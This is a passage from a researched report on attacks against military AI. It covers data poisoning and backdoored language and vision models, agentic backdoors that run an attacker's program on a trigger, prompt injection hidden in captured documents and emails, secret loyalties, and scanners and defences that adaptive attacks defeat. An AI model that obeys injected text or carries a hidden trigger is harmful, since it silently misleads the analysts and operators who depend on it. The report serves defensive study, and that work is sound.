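The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. Another possible reason, based on the linear classifier, is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo what the model has learned about it. In a separate experiment, however, the team gave an existing model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as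 they continued training on clean text alone.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so the result does not establish that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", as the trade publication ExecutiveGov says. The backdoor also made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and easy to notice. A backdoor that made intelligence summaries slightly too optimistic about one sector of the front would be more useful to an enemy, but the study does not estimate how many documents that would take. In another of the study's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Those examples were placed in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set used for later training, which outsiders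 can rarely reach.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic adds in its own account that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their documents into the training set, and that the exact number required matters less.

### Reaching the training set and surviving later training

Two papers from 2026 take up those open questions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text posted in a website's comment section ends up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages in a large public web crawl. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters that developers use to remove junk:

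0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would need to post about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. That is a lot of work for one person, but automated posting software could do it, and states already run large online propaganda campaigns.

The evidence conflicts on how a model's size affects whether poisoning survives later training on clean data. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to prefer one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that their backdoor worked better in larger models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that type commands on a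 computer, using clean data for every stage after the first. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company would type routinely. After all the clean training, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and its scores on ability tests matched those of a clean model. The poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if documenting routine software, and contained no sample conversations for a filter to catch.

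The high success rate required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was 1.4 per cent in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents. The backdoor was also a mild preference in one paper and a fixed command in the other, which may explain why size had opposite effects. Together, the two papers make it unsafe to assume that later training removes a backdoor, but they don't support an estimate of how many documents a subtle military backdoor would need.

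This command would fail on a classified network, because the agent could not reach the attacker's server. The choice of trigger is more worrying for armed forces, because a military equivalent might be the name of a regiment or a river, which the victim's own staff would type every day.

### Downloads, labels, updates and insiders

Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) says that developers of software that looks for intruders on military networks also turn to open data, because good labelled data is scarce. A trigger hidden in that open data could teach the software to classify an intruder's traffic as harmless.

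Engineers can read the source code that comes with a downloaded model, but this would not reveal a backdoor, which would consist of slight changes to a very large number of parameters. Methods for scanning those parameters exist, but they have limits.

The broadest survey of these routes is *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models. It separates sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion includes political bias, which evaluators can find by asking many questions, and backdoors, which Banerjee and Aarne consider already feasible. They also describe "secret loyalties", where a model works towards an attacker's goals across a wide range of situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities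 this requires but might soon. Their military example is a hypothetical drone that performs normally until it detects a certain marking and then fails to engage.

Outsiders can poison public data but can't control what gets through the developer's filters, whereas insiders can read the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check fine-tuning data less carefully than web data, perhaps because they underestimate the threat from insiders. Much of the fine-tuning data comes from contractors, whom a hostile intelligence service could infiltrate, as Souly and colleagues note. For a military model that detects vehicles, the equivalent contractor is the firm that draws boxes round vehicles in the training images. A labeller who wanted to hide one type of launcher from the model could leave it unboxed.

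Careful inspection of training data may not catch poisoning by a skilled insider. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers used a language model to screen the training examples and told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for, but it still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

An attacker can also replace the finished model file, for instance during a software update. The usual defence is a checksum, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. The maker signs the checksum, and the drone's computer recalculates it and compares the two before loading the model. This works well against swapped files but doesn't protect against poisoned data, because the backdoor is already in the file when the maker signs the checksum.

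Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers because they have the money, the patience and a record of sabotaging industrial equipment. They consider insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely to try, but think terrorists would be limited to crude methods. These are two analysts' judgements, based on few known cases.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection requires no access to training data or model files. Suppose a brigade captures an enemy supply office and scans 300 pages of its ledgers. Software converts the scans to text, and a language model summarises the text and ranks the sites it mentions as possible targets. The enemy has added a sentence to one page in pale print that a tired clerk would miss. It tells automated readers to treat the depot at the brickworks as abandoned and leave it off any list.

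Because the model receives the analyst's request and the 300 pages as one stream of text, it may follow the enemy's sentence as if the analyst had written it. If it does, the summary omits the brickworks but is fluent and correct about every other site.

An ordinary forgery could also claim that the depot was empty, but an analyst would weigh that claim against the rest of the file. The injected sentence changes how the model handles the other 299 pages, including any that record trucks arriving at the brickworks every night. The analyst could discover the omission by reading those pages, but the software is meant to spare analysts that reading.

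Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a civilian version of this in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply.

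The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates across the models ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Half a per cent sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

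1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 39 per cent. If each has an 8.5 per cent chance, it is over 99.9 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a hundred copies of a sentence that fails once will probably all fail, so these figures only indicate how quickly small risks can add up.

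Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the model. Participants could read the preceding conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and saw the model's replies. Whoever wrote the captured ledger would have none of this information. But some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, so an enemy could practise on a commercial model and hope the attack also works on the target. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may not match how armed forces use them.

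Newer models have replaced several of those in the competition, and developers now test them with automated attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test by Gray Swan, which ran the competition. An attacking model called Shade wrote injections for 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants. The report warns against comparing scores between models, partly because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so another company's model may look safer than it is.

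### Defences and their limits

Developers have tried filtering the incoming text, monitoring the output, and training models to give the operator's instructions priority. Several defences had reported attack success rates of zero. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues showing that adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, easily get past such defences. The 0.5 per cent rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is a better guide to what a well-defended model of that period could do, because people were trying to break the model for money.

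Other defences restrict what the model can do, in case it fails. Hu and colleagues recommend giving an agent as few permissions as possible, running it in a sealed environment, and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. These measures suit an agent that might delete files or send messages. They are much less useful in the brickworks example, where the harm is a line missing from a summary and there is no suspicious command to block. Summarising each page separately would help more, because a hidden sentence could then affect only the summary of its own page, but the model would miss connections between pages, which analysts also want.

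### Why an isolated network still takes in enemy text

Cutting an intelligence network off from the internet prevents attackers from logging in and makes it hard to get stolen data out. Text still comes in, because the network exists to hold material about the enemy, much of which the enemy wrote. Staff use discs or one-way links to bring in captured papers, the contents of seized phones, intercepted messages and translated news reports. Security software checks these files for viruses, but a prompt injection is ordinary language and contains no malicious code. The language model also comes from outside the network and was trained on text from the public web.

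Isolation still makes the attacker's job harder. An attacker who plants a document can't see the summary, adjust the wording and try again, as the competition's participants could. They would have to write something that works the first time on an unknown model, or plant many variants and risk an alert analyst finding one.

### Evidence from military systems

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed a case of poisoning, a backdoor or prompt injection in a fielded military system. ExecutiveGov's article on the danger to defence AI, for example, relies on civilian experiments, a hypothetical about doctored pictures of enemy vehicles, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Researchers found popular chatbots citing the network's pages, which is evidence that state propaganda reaches commercial models. But chatbots can also cite pages they find through web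 search, so the citations do not prove that the pages were in the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already happening "in the wild". They cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. Pliny reported that the text let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. The source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and the target was a public chatbot.

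The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a working backdoor produces no alarm and an army that found one would probably classify the discovery. The civilian results on prompt injection apply fairly directly, since Maven's users work with ChatGPT and Grok and the competition included models from both families. The case for applying civilian results to poisoned vision models is weaker, because the TNO attack either failed most of the time or visibly damaged the detector, and nobody has published a test on a military dataset of realistic size.

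## What unintended behaviour could a successful attack produce?

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or machine acts on it. There is usually a check before that happens, such as a second sensor, an officer's approval or a limit on where a vehicle may go, so an attacker has to get past the check as well as fool the model. There are no confirmed attacks to study, so the best evidence on how errors spread comes from failures with ordinary causes.

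### A target missed

*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives the example of altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. A pattern on the launcher's roof might have the same effect. If the detector misses the launcher, it won't be added to the list from which staff choose targets, and the enemy could still fire it.

Staff can guard against this by checking footage in which the software found nothing. If they check a random 2 per cent of those clips and the launcher appears in ten, the chance that they view at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, they would have to check about a fifth of all the "empty" footage, which is much of the work the software was meant to save. If the crew moves rarely and appears in only three clips, a 2 per cent check has a 6 per cent chance of including one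 of them, and the person who views it still has to notice the launcher.

Radar would help unless the enemy has also hidden the launcher from radar or timed its movements for when no radar is overhead. The human side of the problem is what psychologists call errors of omission, in which people fail to act because an automated system gave no alert (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

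### A civilian object or a friendly unit marked as a target

An enemy might want a false positive of this kind because friendly fire kills soldiers and destroys their trust in the software, while a strike on civilians can drive away a government's allies. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that a military may also cause civilian harm by accident, when it poisons an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system. For example, the hypothetical army painted yellow diamonds on civilian buses so that an enemy's detector would learn to ignore the diamonds on the army's own ammunition trucks. When the enemy discovers the trick, its engineers may retrain the detector to treat a diamond as the sign of a military vehicle, and the detector could then identify the buses as targets.

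The error passes from the false box to a target list, then to software that proposes a weapon, then to an officer who approves the strike. The officer can check the target against a list of protected sites, the reported positions of friendly units, and other intelligence. The list of protected sites can include a hospital but not a bus, because buses move. Position reports stop when the enemy jams the radios or a unit goes silent to avoid detection. Other intelligence helps only if it is independent, and a report that seems to confirm the box may come from an analyst who had already seen the box.

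That leaves the officer's own judgement. A source familiar with US policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The practical question is how often an officer in that position catches the mistake, whoever is legally responsible for such a strike.

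### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on this in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft whether it was their own side's or an enemy's. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

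In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to identify the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were an estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets, or about one in twelve, and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and background in AI. Even the cadets' rate could matter for a target list, which can contain hundreds of entries.

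Kahn and colleagues found that participants made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure is probably inflated, because the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easy rounds in which an AI gave advice. It therefore seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. But the error does occur outside experiments. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian before shooting it down in 1988. Teaching operators to distrust their software is therefore not a safe remedy for attacks on it.

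Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5 per cent against 4.6) when they had read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible with a system that has no backdoor, but a model with a backdoor also passes its tests, and well-trained operators would trust it for that reason. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This would help an attacker who saves a trigger for one important day, because operators will not have seen the software fail for months.

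The experiment probably understates that danger, since its adviser was wrong half the time. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind that matters when a detector misses a target. The cadets had only a few bonus points at stake.

Civilian research suggests that effort and expertise both affect whether people rely too much on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found over-reliance and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. An experienced image analyst may thus be a better safeguard than the averages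 imply, provided that rejecting a box takes no more effort than accepting one. Training is no help if, as Kahn and colleagues warn, operators are under standing orders to trust the algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### A vehicle that stops or goes astray

An autonomous vehicle's motors carry out the model's commands within a fraction of a second, without human approval. A misleading pattern on the ground could turn the vehicle off its route, and an input that takes unusually long to process could leave the vehicle without a command.

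The usual safeguard is a separate, simpler program that stops the vehicle or sends it home if it goes too fast, crosses a boundary or loses contact with its operator. This program doesn't rely on the vision model, so an image that fools the model has no effect on it, but a false satellite-navigation signal can make it calculate that the vehicle is still inside its boundary when it has left. A remote operator could take over, unless the enemy is jamming the link. An attacker may also want the vehicle to stop, because a halted truck blocks the convoy behind it.

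A stationary vehicle can be dangerous even without an enemy involved, as a US Navy test off California showed in July 2025. A drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed. In another test weeks earlier, a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, according to the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the setbacks to software problems, failed communications and human error.

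### A commander given a false picture

In the spring, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of secret signals intelligence and open sources, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which went out. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation. The account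 rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

An enemy could try to cause an error like this, though nobody has suggested that one did so here. Shippers write manifests, and a third country that wanted a clash between the United States and China could put a misleading description or a prompt injection into one. The safeguard is a person who checks the original material before forces move. Here it worked, but very late. One likely reason is that the second use of AI put the chatbot's mistake into the format of an ordinary intelligence report, so readers had no sign of where it came from. Intelligence officials also told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

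Going back to the original would not help if an attacker had forged it. The officials would then need a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as photographs of the ship being loaded. They would also need to know that their other reports did not all derive from the same manifest.

### From battlefield errors to crises between states

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026) examines how deliberate attacks on AI could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first. The UK Foreign Office commissioned both. The study of attacks analyses five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible effects on stability. Such scenarios can show how an attack might lead to a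 crisis, but not how likely that is.

The study's first finding is that British defence loses credibility with enemies and allies if they merely believe that Britain's AI is easy to fool. No attack has to take place, because deterrence depends on what an opponent expects a country's forces to be able to do.

RAND Europe also found that adversarial attacks may tip the balance in favour of the offence. Saltini's reasons for expecting this are that attacking a model often takes less skill and money than building one, and that making a model more robust often reduces its performance. However, Zhang and colleagues had earlier concluded that many attacks meant to hide objects are impractical to design and deploy. Any advantage may also be brief, since engineers can retrain a model once they notice an attack. Even a brief advantage can be dangerous, because a government with an attack that will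 work only once has a reason to use it early in a crisis, before the opponent updates its software.

The spread of attack tools to non-state groups makes it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack. Banerjee and Aarne expected terrorists to be limited to crude methods, but even a group incapable of an attack can make attribution harder if it is a plausible suspect that a state can blame. The study also found that malfunctions are hard to tell from attacks, which creates room for miscalculation, and that conventional and nuclear command systems overlap.

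The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI adds no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability to existing cyber risks. The consequences change, however, because once commanders depend on AI, interference with its data or computers affects their ability to see, decide and act. The researchers worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and drew on expert interviews, a workshop and scenarios. They consider people the most vulnerable element because people can fall for phishing, are prone to cognitive bias and can lose skills they no longer practise.

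Saltini disagrees, and writes that AI is vulnerable to cyber attack in ways that traditional platforms are not. The dispute is partly about categories. Painting a truck to fool a detector resembles camouflage, which is very old, and poisoning a dataset resembles other sabotage. The Atlantic Council's description could mislead a defender in one respect, though, because good network security does not stop a painted truck from fooling a detector.

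The workshop also gave some reason to doubt that AI as such makes nuclear war more likely. When participants ranked responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by swarms of AI-enabled drones, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and regarded using a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse as politically unacceptable. The Atlantic Council concludes that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties drive escalation, whether or not the weapon uses AI. It does agree with RAND Europe that complex systems have accidents, and that these can be difficult to distinguish from foreign interference.

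### Accident or attack?

Suppose, for illustration, that military AI fails 1,000 times during a crisis, and that 100 of these failures are attacks and 900 are accidents. A particular pattern, such as a boat that stops dead and ignores commands, appears in 60 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the accidents. The pattern is three times as likely in an attack as in an accident, but it appears in 60 attacks and 180 accidents, so the chance that any one such failure is an attack is 60 ÷ 240, or 25 per cent.

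A more suspicious government might start from the belief that 400 of the 1,000 failures are attacks. It would expect the pattern in 240 attacks and 120 accidents, and would put the chance of an attack at 240 ÷ 360, or 67 per cent. The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance of an attack divided by the chance of an accident:

odds after the failure = odds before × 3

Applying the rule again gives each government's belief after a second failure of the same kind.

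| Starting belief | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% |

Both governments have seen the same evidence, but after one failure only the suspicious one thinks an attack is more likely than not. The figures in the last column hold only if the two failures are independent, and boats that run the same software tend to fail for the same reason. If one bug caused both failures, the second is almost no evidence of sabotage, and a government that overlooks this could become nearly certain of an attack without good evidence.

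A government may retaliate before it is nearly certain that it was attacked. Suppose its leaders think that ignoring a real attack would be four times as bad as retaliating for an accident. If p is the chance that it was an attack, retaliating looks better to them whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 20 per cent. Even the less suspicious government, which puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent, would therefore retaliate, although it thinks an accident is three times as likely.

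Suppose it does so by jamming the rival's drones. The rival knows that it attacked nobody, so it sees the jamming as unprovoked aggression. Its initial estimate of the chance that the next failure is an attack rises from 10 to 40 per cent. A glitch that would have raised that estimate to 25 per cent now raises it to 67 per cent. Both sides have become more hostile for reasons that seem sound to them, although no one has yet attacked an AI system.

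The drone boat accident shows how little it might take to start this. If it had happened in a disputed strait with a rival's ship nearby, officers would have seen one boat stall and another hit it at speed, much as if someone had taken control of both. Investigators could look for signs of an attack, such as a changed checksum on a model file or radio interference in the minutes before the stall, but that can take days. A careful attacker would also imitate a common malfunction, which pushes the ratio of three towards one. At a ratio of one, the failure gives the government no reason to change its earlier view of whether an attack was likely.

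Such a mistake would be most dangerous where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain this entanglement in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An enemy trying to win a conventional battle might corrupt the software that reads the satellites' data, and the United States might mistake this for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. Chernavskikh and Palayer would call the result inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses its rival's threshold without expecting to. They distinguish it from accidental escalation, which follows from mistaken or unauthorised actions. RAND Europe warns of an accidental attack on the nuclear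 command system itself. Saltini describes another route, in which corrupted surveillance data reaches nuclear commanders and creates a false impression of an imminent threat.

Saltini wants humans to oversee these systems and to be able to return to manual control when something looks wrong. That safeguard is weaker if the false data looks normal, or if operators have lost their manual skills through disuse, a problem that both SIPRI and the Atlantic Council raise. RAND Europe recommends that governments prepare fallback systems, review serious incidents, and agree red lines and communication channels with their adversaries in advance. A government could use such a channel to say at once that it did not cause a failure. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had carried out the attack would probably say the same.

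## Which laboratory tests reveal these flaws, and what do they miss?

An army that already knows how its detector fails can more easily tell, in a crisis, whether a strange failure was an attack. Much of that knowledge can come from laboratory tests, in which a tester runs the model on a computer and can try thousands of inputs in an afternoon. Armed forces count these tests as part of TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), the checks meant to show that a system does what it should.

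### Attacking the model

To test a classifier against evasion attacks, a tester needs the model, a set of labelled pictures, and a limit on how much an attacker may change each picture. Software uses the model's gradient to look for a change within that limit that makes the model mislabel the picture. The tester then calculates the model's accuracy under attack, which is the share of pictures it still labels correctly. In RAND's experiment with tiny pictures, accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker had the model's exact parameters.

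A model's measured accuracy under attack can be too high but never too low. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. Testers therefore run several attacks and count a picture as safe only if all of them fail. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures correctly. One attack fools it on 400 of them and another on 350, with 250 pictures fooling it under both. The first attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60 per cent and the second 65 per cent, but together they fool the model on 500 pictures, which leaves 50 per cent.

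The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) warns against testing only with weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. RAND used that method, so a stronger attack would probably have pushed its network's score below 8 per cent. According to the survey, a test is also of very limited use if the attacker ignores the defence.

Defensive distillation shows how a defence can disable existing attacks but leave the weakness in place. Its designers reported in 2015 that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The method trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, in a way that makes the second network almost completely certain of every answer. Rounding these extreme probabilities makes the gradient zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction in which to move. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness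 of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) computed the gradient from the raw scores instead, before the network turned them into probabilities, and their attacks succeeded every time.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did the same to thirteen published defences and got round all of them. For each one, the researchers read the original paper, looked for a reason the defence might still fail, and built an attack on that weakness. The designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but had stopped too early. The paper argues that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, though it does not claim that the techniques are worthless. The ARMOR test on a real car did not include a strong adaptive attack.

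### Proving that no small change will work

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Nobody can change that label without moving the picture by at least a distance R:

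R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Since 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With s = 0.5, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies labelled "tank" and 10 per cent "truck",

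R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change by much. The worst case is a flat boundary between the two labels. If 90 per cent of the cloud lies on the tank side of such a boundary, the cloud's centre is 1.28 standard deviations (0.64) from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far to produce a tie.

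The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A distance of 0.64 is enough to change all of them by 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody would see.

A physical patch changes far fewer values, but changes each by much more. The two-metre decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated was about 36 pixels wide in the drone's image, so it covered about 3,888 colour values (36 × 36 pixels × 3 colours). If the decal changes each value by 0.5, the distance is 0.5 × √3,888, or about 31, which is nearly fifty times the certified radius. The classifier might still withstand the decal, but the proof no longer applies. To extend the radius to 31 with the same probabilities, s would have to be about 24, and noise that strong would obscure a picture whose values run from 0 to 1.

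Even inside the radius, the guarantee is only that the label stays the same, and the label may be wrong. On a large public set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of pictures. They ran the classifier 100,000 times to certify each picture, which a small drone could not do in flight.

Other methods do certify against patches. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, masks different parts of an image, so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, and compares the classifier's answers. It certified 62 per cent of test photographs against a single square patch that filled 2 per cent of the image. Drone footage is harder because a mask large enough to hide a patch on a truck's roof may also hide most of the truck.

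### Scanning for backdoors

An evasion test starts from ordinary pictures, so it may never produce the trigger that activates a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 to develop scanners that look for backdoors in finished models, and work began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that buyers often can't see the training data, so the scanners had to work without it.

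The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half with a backdoor. Research teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The table shows the best results Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, the more successful of the two main methods.

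| Type of model | Round | Test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Text classifier | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifier | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language model | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

In trigger inversion, the scanner searches for one small pattern that pushes many different pictures towards the same wrong label. The calculation is much the same as the one used to design an adversarial patch. If an unusually small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The other method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. In the linear tank classifier, a weight of −4 among weights of about 0.01 would stand out. A deep network spreads the same effect over many parameters, and Reese and colleagues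 found that the signs became too faint in large models. Weight analysis also works best with a reference set of similar models, which an army buying a single detector may not have.

BAIT, a scanner for language models built by a team at Purdue University, searches for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. Once a model that has learned a fixed reply is given the first word, it assigns unusually high probability to the rest. BAIT tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as an opening, after a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the same continuation recurs. It won both language-model rounds. It would probably miss a backdoor with no fixed reply, such as one that makes summaries slightly too optimistic about one sector of the front.

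The perfect score for language models comes from tests on twelve models, and every backdoor in them worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later took four scanners with perfect scores and ran them on models whose backdoors were less reliable. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to find. But an enemy could easily settle for a weaker backdoor, since a mark that hides each truck half the time would still get about 50 trucks in a column of 100 past.

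False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a scanner can mistake a pattern that exploits a shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. An enemy could exploit one too, so the alarm is not entirely false, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

A scanner's alarms are also less reliable when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had a backdoor, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If an army buys 1,000 models and only 10 have a backdoor, the scanner flags 9 of those and 99 clean ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are correct. The army would need a second, slower examination to find out which of the 108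 flagged models have a backdoor.

Scanners also tended to work best on the round they were tuned for. Several that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next, although some teams' later scanners did better on models from other rounds. Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. One technique cut the success rate of triggers in image classifiers to 7 per cent while keeping accuracy on clean pictures at 96 per cent, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

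### Shared attack tools

Writing a good attack from scratch for every test takes time, and laboratories that write their own can't easily compare results. DARPA launched the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) programme in 2019, partly to solve this. DARPA (2019) explained at the launch that existing defences had been designed for specific attacks chosen in advance.

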